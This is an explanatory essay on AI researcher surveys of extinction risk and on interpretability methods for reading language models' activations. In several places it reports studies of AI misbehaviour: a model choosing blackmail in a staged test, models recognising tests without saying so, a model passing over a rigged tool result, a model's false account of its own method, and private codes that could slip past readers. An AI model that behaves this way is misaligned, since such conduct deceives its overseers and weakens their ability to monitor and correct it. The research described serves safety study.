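Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 survey questions and declined to answer them. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He objected in particular to questions in which respondents had to assume that machines would eventually outperform people at everything, which not every researcher accepts. He argued that almost any answer to such a question could be used to support alarm. He also doubted that most respondents had carefully analyzed the risk, and said that useful answers would require paying people to do so.

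The objection about assumptions applies to the broad question on good and bad outcomes, but not to the three questions in the table, which did not include that instruction and had medians just as high or higher. Dietterich's other point is harder to answer, because respondents were not asked to justify their numbers. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, regretted taking part for a similar reason: the questions did not specify how humanity would die out.

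Some critics also distrust the survey because its funder, Open Philanthropy, promotes effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as one of the main threats to humanity's survival. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting AI to cause extinction. She thinks it is worth knowing whether most researchers consider the risk real, and that at least one survey should include the question.

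She answers the criticisms of her method in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", so people who feared AI had no obvious reason to reply more often than others. AI Impacts offered each respondent $50, and 95 per cent of those who answered any question reached the end of the survey. Most tellingly, respondents who had thought only a little, or very little, about the social effects of machines smarter than humans also gave a median estimate of 5 per cent for extinction or disempowerment.

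This is strong evidence that committed campaigners did not produce the result. It also means that some of the estimates came from people with hardly any view on the subject, who may have picked 5 per cent as a convenient way to say "unlikely, but possible". Grace herself calls the answers rough estimates. They are a poor measure of how dangerous AI is, but they refute the claim that nobody who works on AI takes the danger seriously.

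AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, and according to the FAQ, the results were due soon. The figures above reflect researchers' views less than a year after ChatGPT appeared.

### What worries researchers most

In the other large survey, conducted in June and July 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London asked researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let them answer in their own words. They argue that asking for the probability of extinction treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and hides how varied and uncertain their opinions are. One researcher read the 3,718 answers and sorted them into about 50 categories, giving some answers two or three labels.

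No single worry dominated. Malicious use was the most common, at 10.6 per cent, followed by misuse (9.9), misinformation (8.8) and lost jobs (7.1). Alignment and control stood at 4.0 per cent, the "black box" problem at 3.8 and existential risk at 3.4. Almost a quarter of answers mentioned some form of bad, careless or excessive use. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers see AI much as Narayanan and Kapoor do, as a normal technology.

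The 3.4 per cent is a narrow count. The answer "AGI is approaching but we are not ready in terms of safety", for example, went under "safety". Adding existential risk, alignment and control, advanced AI, safety and human disempowerment gives 12 per cent, or somewhat less if some answers had more than one of these labels. This is a generous upper figure for those five categories, because not everyone who mentions AGI fears it. Ananya Karanam, who sorted the answers, acknowledges that the 3 per cent figure "doesn't tell the full story". She also writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that many respondents worried about misuse without saying what kind they meant. The team's own example of "misuse", as opposed to malicious use, is a complaint that a powerful tool can fall into "the wrong hands". The boundaries between categories are clearly loose, and an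 answer about malicious use could refer to anything from faked photographs to an engineered plague.

The result would be compatible with the one from AI Impacts even if every answer had been sorted correctly. A researcher might be almost certain that AI-written falsehoods will distort elections in the next few years, and also see a 10 per cent chance that AI will eventually wipe out humanity. AI Impacts would count her among those who give extinction at least a 10 per cent chance, while O'Donovan and colleagues would count her under misinformation. If 50 researchers in every 100 thought extinction at least 5 per cent likely, and 47 of those 50 worried more about something else, both surveys would be right.

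An expert may believe there is a 10 per cent chance of extinction without worrying about it above all else. A 10 per cent chance of killing 8 billion people amounts, on average, to 800 million deaths, but people seldom choose their worries by multiplying, and they tend to worry more about harm they can already see. An expert who gives that figure may also not quite believe it.

The AI Impacts survey provides direct evidence that concern about extinction and concern about misinformation can exist together. The researchers' median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5 to 10 per cent. About half of them also rated how much concern 11 possible developments deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information ranked highest, with 86 per cent saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern, followed by the manipulation of public opinion (79 per cent) and dangerous groups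 using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses (73 per cent).

### Benefits, explanations and the black box

O'Donovan and colleagues found researchers much more positive about AI than the public. Some 87 per cent of researchers thought its benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and 9 per cent thought the risks were greater. In a 2023 survey of the British public, the corresponding figures were 57 and 28 per cent. But both groups named the same three ways AI was most likely to harm people: disinformation, use of data without consent and cybercrime.

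Researchers also placed less weight, on average, than the British public on explaining an AI system's decisions. The survey offered four statements about how to balance explanation against accuracy. Researchers may know better how much performance would suffer if explanations were required, or they may be used to working with systems that nobody can explain.

AI researchers do not seem to think the problem of understanding AI systems is solved. In 2023 AI Impacts asked 912 researchers whether users of typical leading systems in 2028 would be able to know "the true reasons" for a particular choice, meaning a correct and intelligible account of the system's internal decision-making. Only 20 per cent thought this more likely than not. A few months later, O'Donovan and colleagues asked people for their greatest worry, and fewer than 4 per cent named the black-box problem. The samples differ,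 and some people who worry about alignment or bias may do so partly because they cannot see inside the systems. Still, the two results together suggest that many researchers accept Amodei's premise that nobody can properly explain what these systems do, but do not share his alarm.

Their answers to other questions in the AI Impacts survey were also mixed. After reading a summary of Stuart Russell's argument about machines that do exactly what people ask for rather than what they want, more than half called alignment a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. But they did not generally think it was more valuable to work on now than other problems in AI. In a separate group of respondents, 55 per cent said people's concerns about future risks were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of AI research.

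All these answers are now old. O'Donovan and colleagues published theirs in March 2026, but their respondents wrote in the summer of 2024, before companies released models that reason at length before answering. The responses also predate the reports that Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in a staged test and that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised some of its tests, as well as the attack by OpenAI's agents on an outside company, which Amodei cited in September 2026. Such events might have moved people towards fear of losing control, or might equally have confirmed the fears of those who put malicious use first, since criminals can use the same abilities.

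### A broader kind of catastrophe

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study by the MIT FutureTech research group and the University of Queensland, reports more recent figures. It used the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates anonymously, see one another's estimates and reasons, and may then revise their own. Between September and November 2025, 272 specialists from 37 countries took part in up to three rounds. For each risk they knew about, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm it might cause by 2030, from negligible to catastrophic.

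On average, the specialists gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if organisations and governments took no further precautions. The highest figures were 21.5 per cent for AI systems with dangerous capabilities and 21 per cent for AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks. The specialists gave AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones about a 17 per cent chance, falling to 9 per cent if people took practical, affordable precautions.

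These numbers describe a less severe event than extinction, so they are not directly comparable with a 5 per cent chance of extinction at any time, even if they look far more alarming. A catastrophe here meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm to things such as democracy or privacy. A million people is about one in 8,000 of the world's population, and the costliest hurricanes have caused more than $100 billion of damage. Saeri and colleagues raised the financial threshold from $10 billion because some AI risks already cost more than that every year. Experts could give such estimates without expecting a machine takeover. For example, they gave environmental harm, which includes data centres' energy use, a 12 per cent chance of catastrophe even with precautions.

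Saeri and colleagues point out that forecasting tournaments with a much stricter threshold, such as 800 million deaths, produced estimates between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent for 2030. The difference in definition explains some of the gap. Who was asked probably explains some of the rest, since specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than people with a record of accurate forecasting do.

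MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) warns against combining the figures for the 18 risks into a single total, because the risks overlap to an unknown degree. For example, an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If each risk had a 10 per cent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be about 85 per cent (1 − 0.9¹⁸) with 18 independent risks, but 10 per cent if all 18 described the same possible event.

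All the specialists in the study also picked the three risks that most concerned them. Although they work on AI risk, they did not agree on what to fear most. Weapons and cyberattacks got 26.8 per cent, the concentration of power 23.5 and disinformation 22.1. Random picks would have given each risk 12.5 per cent.

### Who was asked, and who is missing

Estimates are much higher when a survey draws on people who already care about the danger. In February 2026, 59 people invited to a summit on existential risk, most of them leading figures in AI safety, estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their median was 25 per cent, but individual answers ran from 5 to 95 per cent, which shows how much people who share the concern still disagree. Because the respondents were deliberately chosen and work on the problem, their median can't be generalized to AI researchers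 as a whole. They also interpreted the question differently. One put the chance of extinction below 10 per cent but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which might not make the future bad.

Audiences can be self-selected in the same way. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people attending an event at Harvard University gave a median answer of between 40 and 60 per cent to a version of the AI Impacts question before the event began. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, three-quarters of a group of mostly junior AI professionals gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10 per cent chance. In the AI Impacts survey, 38 per cent of researchers gave such outcomes at least a 10 per cent chance.

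The broader surveys avoid this kind of selection better, but most of the people they approached never replied.

| Survey | Answers collected | Respondents | Response rate | Staff of AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | October 2023 | 2,778 authors from six leading AI conferences and journals | 15% | People in industry were 61% as likely to reply as the average researcher |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | June and July 2024 | 4,260 authors of AI papers in an online archive | 4.3% | 23% of respondents worked in industry or government |
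| Saeri and colleagues | September to November 2025 | 272 specialists in AI risk | 20% of tracked invitations | Nine people from leading AI companies |
| Survey of safety leaders | February 2026 | 59 people invited to a summit | Not given | Not given |

O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6 per cent, but this counts everyone who started the survey. They analysed 4,260 responses to 99,516 invitations, or 4.3 per cent. They offered no payment and, unlike AI Impacts, did not report comparing respondents with non-respondents. AI Impacts considers its own method much stronger for these reasons. That seems fair about recruitment, but better recruitment does not make respondents better at estimating the chance of extinction.

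Saeri and colleagues had a higher response rate, but they looked for people with experience of AI risk. About two-fifths of the panel came through other routes, including a public form where people could nominate themselves. The researchers warn that such volunteers may be more worried than other experts.

Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the "stochastic parrots" paper and works at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation to the AI Impacts survey because she seldom answers strangers who want her to do more work. She told Scientific American that surveys like this probably attract junior people. AI Impacts found that researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69 per cent as likely to reply as the average, which supports her view. She also complained that the survey left out the main conferences on AI ethics, where more people probably worry about discrimination than about extinction.

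The most important gap in the surveys concerns staff at the leading laboratories, who build the systems in dispute and can see unpublished results. The surveys either reached few of them or did not count them separately. In the AI Impacts survey, people in industry and in universities had the same median estimate of the chance of extinction, 5 per cent. In the survey by O’Donovan and colleagues, Karanam found that about the same share of people in each sector named existential risk. Employees of firms were more likely than others to say the public worries too much. But "industry" includes everyone from engineers at Anthropic to analysts at a bank, so none of these surveys can show how many of the people who train the most advanced models fear them.

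## What researchers can read inside a trained model

Researchers can sometimes find some of the reasons for a model's choices. They have explained one tiny network almost completely, and they can get partial readings from commercial models. The most recent readings are in plain English, but a reading can be easy to understand and still be wrong, so researchers usually test it by changing the corresponding activations and checking whether the output changes as they predicted.

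### Addition on a circle

The best-understood network is a small transformer that learned to add numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reported in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* that they had fully reverse engineered its method. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), the transformer had one layer and worked with the numbers from 0 to 112. When a sum reached 113 or more, the correct answer was the sum minus 113, so 100 + 50 made 37.

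The network treats each number as a turn around a circle. On an ordinary clock, 9 is a turn of 270 degrees and 5 is a turn of 150. One after the other they make 420 degrees, which ends in the same place as a turn of 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. The network represents each turn by its sine and cosine and combines them with a formula from school trigonometry:

cos(ω(a + b)) = cos(ωa) cos(ωb) − sin(ωa) sin(ωb)

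Here a and b are the two numbers and ω is the angle of one step. The network then scores each possible answer c as cos(ω(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) describes these steps in full.

The network adds up scores from several step sizes because one would not be enough to make the right answer stand out. If each step turned the circle by 1/113 of a full turn, or about 3.2 degrees, the right answer would score 1 and its neighbour almost the same, 0.998. If each step turned it 40 times as far, the neighbour would score −0.61. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), Nanda and colleagues found between three and eight step sizes in their networks.

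To check this account, Nanda and colleagues looked for the pattern in the weights and activations, then deleted parts of the computation. If the account is right, deleting the step sizes the network uses should ruin its answers, and deleting others should not.

The explanation also solved a puzzle about training. Such networks first memorise their training examples and fail on all others, then much later start getting the others right quite suddenly, which researchers call grokking. Once Nanda and colleagues knew the mechanism, they measured it throughout training and found that the circular method had developed gradually in the weights before the sudden improvement. Tests of the network's answers alone would not have shown this gradual development. The network later lost its memorised answers.

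Even here, the explanation covers only particular networks. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* notes that different training settings can produce different mechanisms for the same addition task. Whether a network looks intelligible can also depend on the mathematics researchers use to analyse it. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that researchers suspected a messier method in networks that multiply wrap-around numbers because they had analysed multiplication with a tool suited to addition. With that tool, the networks seemed to use a dense mixture of every possible frequency. A more suitable tool reduces the mixture to a few clean frequencies and shows that the network converts multiplication into addition.

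It does so by adding exponents. In arithmetic that wraps around at 7, for example, 3² is 2 (9 − 7) and 3³ is 6 (27 − 21). To multiply 2 by 6, one can add the exponents 2 and 3 to get 3⁵, which is 5 (243 − 238). Multiplying directly gives the same answer (12 − 7).

Nobody has a comparable account of a whole language model. Researchers already knew the mathematics of addition on a circle when they found it in a network, but no textbook formula exists for answering whatever a user types.

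### Splitting activations into features

Sharkey and colleagues pointed out that single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to understand a larger model by finding out what each neuron responds to. The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a combination of neurons.

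Suppose a network has two neurons and needs to represent dogs, France and anger. It could use the activations (1, 0) for dogs, (0, 1) for France and (0.7, 0.7) for anger. Each neuron then responds to two unrelated concepts, so its meaning is unclear unless the two are read together. Even then, someone who sees (0.7, 0.7) cannot be sure whether the text is angry or mentions both dogs and France.

A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that researchers train to separate such combinations. Its first half, the encoder, converts a list of activations x into a much longer list f, in which most entries should be zero. Its second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild the original activations from f. Each entry in f is a candidate feature, meaning a pattern that seems to stand for one concept. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) gives the standard loss, which training makes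 as small as possible on average:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term is the squared difference between the real activations x and the rebuilt ones x̂. The second is the sum of the sizes of all the entries in f, multiplied by λ, a number that researchers choose. A larger λ gives fewer active features but usually a less accurate reconstruction. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) explains that without the second term, the autoencoder could copy the activations into its longer list, and researchers would learn nothing from the copy.

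In the example, anger alone and dogs with France both rebuild (0.7, 0.7) almost perfectly, so the first term is almost the same for both. The penalty is about 1 × λ for anger and 1.4 × λ for the pair, so the autoencoder learns to use anger. This will usually be right if concepts seldom occur together, but it would be wrong for a text about dogs in France.

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) applied sparse autoencoders to language models. Automated scoring rated the resulting features easier to interpret than patterns found by other methods. The paper also tested whether the features affected a model's output, using sentences such as "When Anna and Tom went out, Tom gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Anna". Sparse autoencoders pinpointed the features responsible for the model's choice of name more finely than earlier methods could.

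### Tracing how a model reached an answer

A list of active features doesn't show how they affect one another. In March 2025 Anthropic published *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), which describes a method for tracing these effects. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used the method to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model.

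Besides attention, each layer of a transformer has neurons, which process the information at each token. The researchers trained a substitute for the neurons, made of features. The training again rewarded accurate reconstruction and penalised having many features active. The substitute for Haiku had 30 million features. In a smaller model with 18 layers, the best substitute gave the same most likely next token as the original in only 50 per cent of test cases, though the test left out the easiest tokens.

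For each prompt, the researchers add a correction for whatever the substitute gets wrong. The corrected version gives exactly the same output as the original model but may reach it differently. The researchers then calculate how strongly each active feature raises or lowers the activity of later features. They draw the results as an attribution graph, in which the points are mostly features and the arrows are their effects on one another. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so software keeps only the most influential parts. This typically removes nine-tenths of the points and loses about a fifth of the behaviour the graph explains. Researchers then group related features by hand.

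Because a graph describes the substitute, Lindsey and colleagues treat it as a hypothesis and test it on Haiku itself. In one test, they asked Haiku for a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and it ended the second line with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before it began the second line. The researchers had expected the model to write the line word by word and choose a rhyme only at the end.

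When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku wrote a different line that ended naturally in "habit". This kind of change had an effect only at the line break. In 25 other poems, they inserted features for "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended its line with the inserted word 70 per cent of the time. A line about moonlight that had ended in "night" now ended with "the path of a lone white rabbit". The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. The tool may have missed the rest, or Haiku may not always plan.

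The rhyme is good evidence that a program trained to predict the next word can prepare for a later one. It doesn't show that Haiku makes plans longer than a line of verse, and longer plans are what matter most to those who see AI as dangerous.

To add 36 and 59, Haiku used two groups of features at once. One produced a rough estimate near 92, while the other computed the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked Haiku how it had got this answer, its reply instead described the method taught in school, adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

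The features for adding 6 and 9 also became active in unexpected places. In a list of academic references, Haiku had to supply the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the features for "6 plus 9" with those for "9 plus 9", the model's answer changed to 1998, as their account predicted.

Haiku's false explanation of how it adds weakens Sam Altman's defence of opaque systems. Altman argued that nobody can read a person's neurons either, yet people can explain their thinking. A language model can also explain itself, but it learns to add and to describe addition separately, so its description may not match its method. This is a single example, and people are sometimes wrong about their own thinking too, but it shows why researchers can't rely on asking a model how it works.

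Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published are successes, and even in these the method captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The method also took the attention patterns as given, so it could follow information from one token to another but could not explain why the model had moved it. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, July 2025) began to fill that gap. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method might occasionally "get lucky" and catch a safety problem but would very likely miss important ones. If it found nothing wrong with a model, that would be only slight evidence that the model was safe.

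### Turning activations into English

Someone still has to work out what each feature means, usually by reading the passages that activate it most. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that produces a description directly. Anthropic used it to inspect Claude Opus 4.6 before the model's release.

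The system starts with two copies of the model under study. Researchers train one copy, the verbaliser, to turn the activations at a single token into a few short paragraphs of text. They train the other, the reconstructor, to rebuild the activations from the text alone. The loss is the average squared error of the reconstruction:

L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

Here h is the original list of activations, z is the verbaliser's text and R(z) is the reconstructor's attempt to rebuild h from that text. The verbaliser gets a higher reward when the reconstruction is better, because if the reconstructor can rebuild the activations from the text alone, the text must contain information about them.

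This loss doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable, so two copies of a model could in principle develop a private code. The researchers therefore had another model, Claude Opus 4.5, read pieces of text and suggest what a language model might be processing at the end of each. They first trained both copies on these answers, and added a penalty that discourages the verbaliser from drifting too far. In early experiments without that first stage, some runs ended in gibberish that still reconstructed the activations increasingly well. To look for a hidden code in the final versions, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the useful information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

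The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained, which is the proportion by which using the text reduces the error in predicting the activations, compared with guessing their average every time. The systems in the paper score between 0.6 and 0.8, so 20 to 40 per cent of the variation in the activations remains unexplained. The score doesn't show whether that remainder is unimportant detail or includes something that matters. A score of 0.8 also doesn't mean that 80 per cent of the statements in a description are true.

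Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the descriptions by editing them. They gave Opus 4.6 the couplet about the carrot, and the description at the line break referred to a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", then had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations. They used the difference between the two to push the model's real activations toward the edited version. With a strong enough push, Opus 4.6 stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and most often ended it with "mouse" or "house". The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd, such as one that ended with a mouse in the house of a cat. Replacing the real activations with the edited reconstruction did not change the rhyme.

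The method was more useful for diagnosing a fault. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one such case, the prompt mentioned vodka, but the descriptions repeatedly referred to Russian even before that word appeared. Changing "vodka" to "champagne" still produced a Russian reply. The model seemed to infer from faint clues that the user's first language was Russian.

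This led the researchers to suspect the training data. Someone might have translated foreign prompts into English but left the answers in the original language, which would teach a model to guess a user's hidden native language. They searched the data and found such examples, so people could confirm the cause without trusting the reading of the model. The researchers might have found the same fault by searching the data alone, but they would first have needed to know what to look for.

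In another case, testers had Opus 4.6 do a simple calculation with a code-running tool that they had rigged to return 492 instead of 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer in advance and relied on its own result, and an attribution graph supported this. References to deception appeared in the descriptions only when the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had registered the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive anyone.

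### Unspoken recognition of tests

A model may recognise a test, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes did, without mentioning it. In a version of the scenario in which Claude Opus 4 had resorted to blackmail, Opus 4.6 chose not to blackmail the engineer, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. But the description of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

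Nobody can look up what a model really believes, so the researchers checked whether such descriptions became more or less common when they should:

- They compared tests with real use. Descriptions suggested awareness of a test in only 2 of 50 coding sessions by Anthropic's own staff, and in both the staff were designing tests. The rate was above 5 per cent in 10 of 16 sets of tests, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in writing.
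- They strengthened or weakened the activation pattern associated with being tested. The descriptions changed in the expected direction in all six sets of tests where they tried both.
- They rewrote prompts from 11 sets of tests to be more realistic. The rate fell or stayed the same in every set, though several of the falls were small enough to be due to chance.

This is fairly strong evidence that the method detects something real, but it does not give the probability that a model has recognised a particular test. The researchers sampled 50 tokens from each response and counted the response if even one description mentioned a test, so a different sample size would have changed the rates. On the blackmail test, the method found less awareness than the model expressed in writing, apparently because the sample often missed the relevant sentences.

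The descriptions also contain many false statements, and the rate did not fall during training. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle the passage never mentioned. General themes were more reliable than details, and statements that recurred at several tokens were more often true. Researchers can check claims about the text by reading it, but they can't check claims about the model's intentions this way. The verbaliser is a language model, so it may infer things the activations do not contain.

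It is also impractical to describe more than about 10,000 tokens of a conversation, because each token needs a description of about 500 tokens. The descriptions show what the activations contain at one point, but not how the model computed it.

### Words a model is ready to use

The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic published in July 2026, requires far fewer resources. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) use it to find the words that a set of activations makes a model more likely to produce, immediately or later.

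A Jacobian is a table of slopes. It records how much each number coming out of a calculation would change if each number going in changed slightly. Training uses slopes to find out how the weights affect the loss, while the lens uses them to find out how activations in the middle of a model affect those in its last layer. For each layer, the researchers calculate

J = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(layer)

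The average covers a thousand prompts and includes effects on the current token and all later ones. To read an activation, they multiply it by J and then apply the model's usual last step, which turns activations into a score for every token in its vocabulary. This gives a ranked list of words. An activation might lead to a certain word in one prompt for reasons peculiar to that prompt, so the lens uses an average to identify words that the activation would tend to bring out in many contexts.

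For example, when given the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Claude Opus 4.5 gave the right answer, 49, without writing out any steps. As the researchers moved the lens through the layers, 21 reached the top of the list first, then 42 and finally 49, which are the results of the three steps in order.

Every token in the vocabulary has its own direction in the activations. The J-space is the set of patterns made by adding together a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. About 25 are typically active at once in the middle layers, but many stand for near-synonyms, so they represent fewer separate ideas. The J-space accounts for at most 10 per cent of the variance in the activations, and the lens shows almost nothing about the rest.

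That small share has a large influence on some tasks. In one test, researchers asked the model for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. "Spider" appeared in the lens, though it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the spider direction with the ant direction, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Such swaps worked in 70 per cent of 50 similar prompts on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54 per cent on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

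The researchers also found the patterns for such unspoken steps by another method and split each pattern into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part usually accounted for only 10 to 15 per cent of the pattern's variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61 per cent of cases. Swapping the much larger outside part changed the answer in 28 per cent of cases, and in only 6 per cent when the researchers also held the J-space fixed. Variance is evidently a poor measure of importance, so the 20 to 40 per cent that natural language autoencoders leave out may still matter.

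Other abilities hardly depend on the J-space. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while a model was working on a Spanish passage, the model said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as an author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote good Spanish. Removing the ten strongest J-space directions across many layers nearly eliminated multi-step reasoning, but the model could still classify sentiment and find answers in a text. The lens may therefore reveal deliberate reasoning about deceiving someone but miss a harmful habit that doesn't require such reasoning.

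The researchers acknowledge that the lens is approximate. It works only for concepts that a single token can express, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of a model's layers.

Anthropic invited outside experts to comment on the paper. Its title refers to a theory that information in the human brain becomes conscious when it enters a shared "workspace" that many other processes can use, but Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether models have experiences. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory, call the finding a landmark in consciousness research. They also stress that the model lacks a body, a lasting memory of events and the brain's self-sustaining loops of activity. Four other researchers, most of them at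 the non-profit Eleos AI Research, think there is strong evidence that some of a model's representations have a privileged role in reasoning and reporting. They are less sure that these representations form a single system, since the lens might be collecting items that have little in common except their influence on later words.

The third commentator was Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who had led the work on the addition network. He is convinced that models have a kind of working memory for intermediate results and that the lens gives a useful but imperfect view of it. He is more cautious about some of the safety experiments. In the blackmail test, removing directions for words such as "fake" made malicious behaviour more likely. Nanda points out that the removal may work partly by stopping the model from writing that the scenario is fake, which would itself affect what it does next.

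For Nanda's commentary, his team tried to repeat the results on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The experiments with several languages worked, and telling the model to keep a concept in mind had a moderate effect. The poetry and arithmetic experiments failed. In questions like the one about the spider, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the hidden step, so the test did not show that Qwen used the step. Nanda says the experiments may have failed because his team made mistakes or because Qwen is a weaker model.

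Nanda's team needed only 25 prompts to build its lens, and a rougher version for a model with 397 billion parameters took about an hour on eight chips. Nanda wants to use the lens on Google's Gemini models, mainly to find possible explanations for strange behaviour, which would then be tested with other methods. He expects it to raise many false alarms and miss some of what matters, and he would not be surprised if it were no help in a given investigation. He adds that almost no existing interpretability method offers stronger guarantees.

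## How far these readings fall short

Anthropic now uses natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into English, to inspect models before release, so it matters how often the descriptions are wrong and what they miss. Several tests from 2026 provide some evidence, and the method's developers ran some of the harshest.

### False descriptions that pass the test

Training rewards a description if a second network can rebuild the activation from it. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) object that a description can identify an activation without describing it correctly. For example, a waiter may find the right table from the words "the honeymoon couple" even if the two people are brother and sister.

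Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, measured how much the details matter. The test used a publicly available autoencoder for Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model. Dingeto took 1,517 specific claims from its descriptions, changed each to a false alternative and recorded how much worse the reconstruction became:

Δr = r(z) − r(z′)

Here z is the original description, z′ is that description with one claim changed, and r is the quality of the reconstruction, from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect. The original descriptions scored 0.84, but only about 2 per cent of the changes lowered the score by more than 0.05. If "lime cake" rebuilds an activation as well as "lemon cake", training does not reward the system for naming the right fruit.

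The 2 per cent is a lower bound, because the test is not very sensitive. In a check using a topic known to be in the activations, it found the topic only 28 per cent of the time. The score held up under paraphrasing but fell sharply when Dingeto hid the content words, so it seems to depend on the general subject. This supports the advice in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) to read descriptions for their themes and to confirm findings by other methods.

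Dingeto also built toy systems in which the exact content of every activation was known. In all five runs with standard training, the two halves of the autoencoder developed a private code, false wording that the reconstructor relied on but that a separately trained reconstructor could make little use of. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had looked for such codes in their own systems and found little sign of them. Dingeto explains the Qwen system's errors differently, saying that most of the missing details were not in the activation for the verbaliser to read.

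Longer training does not reliably improve the descriptions. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) followed 12 training runs for a newer Qwen model. Scores on all their tests rose sharply in the first 100 rounds. Over the next 400, the reconstructions kept improving, but the descriptions became less informative about how the model was solving a maths problem and when the book it was reading had been written. They reduced the number of false claims by adding a short final stage in which another model rewarded true statements and penalised false ones. Doing this throughout training made the descriptions vague and full of hedges.

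They also found good evidence that the descriptions contain real information. They asked Qwen to identify the native language of people who wrote essays in English, the age group of bloggers and the period of old books. With almost every wording of the question, Qwen did better when given descriptions of its own activations than when given the text itself. The activations evidently held information that the model could not produce when asked directly.

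Even an accurate description may mislead if the model's concepts differ from people's. Been Kim, who leads an interpretability team at Google, has argued that language models use words like ours within a completely different conceptual framework, according to The New York Times' *We Don’t Really Know How A.I. Works. That’s a Problem*. The successful swaps in the previous section, such as replacing a spider with an ant, show that some of a model's concepts are close enough to ours to predict what it will do, but not that this holds for concepts such as honesty or harm, where a small difference could matter a great deal.

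### What a reading leaves out

In Dingeto's toy systems, simple classifiers could recover some facts from the activations 55 to 72 per cent of the time, but the descriptions were right about them only 15 to 26 per cent of the time. The choice of layer matters too. Bazzani and Mossing tested models that other researchers had trained to keep a word secret. The standard autoencoder revealed six of the words more reliably from an early layer than from the layer it had been trained to read.

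Omissions are worse for safety than inventions, because researchers can investigate a false alarm but have nothing to follow up when a description leaves out deception.

Sparse autoencoders, which split activations into features, also lose information. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found this in March 2025, when they tested whether features could help with the practical task of recognising that a user wants a chatbot to do something harmful.

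### When simpler methods win

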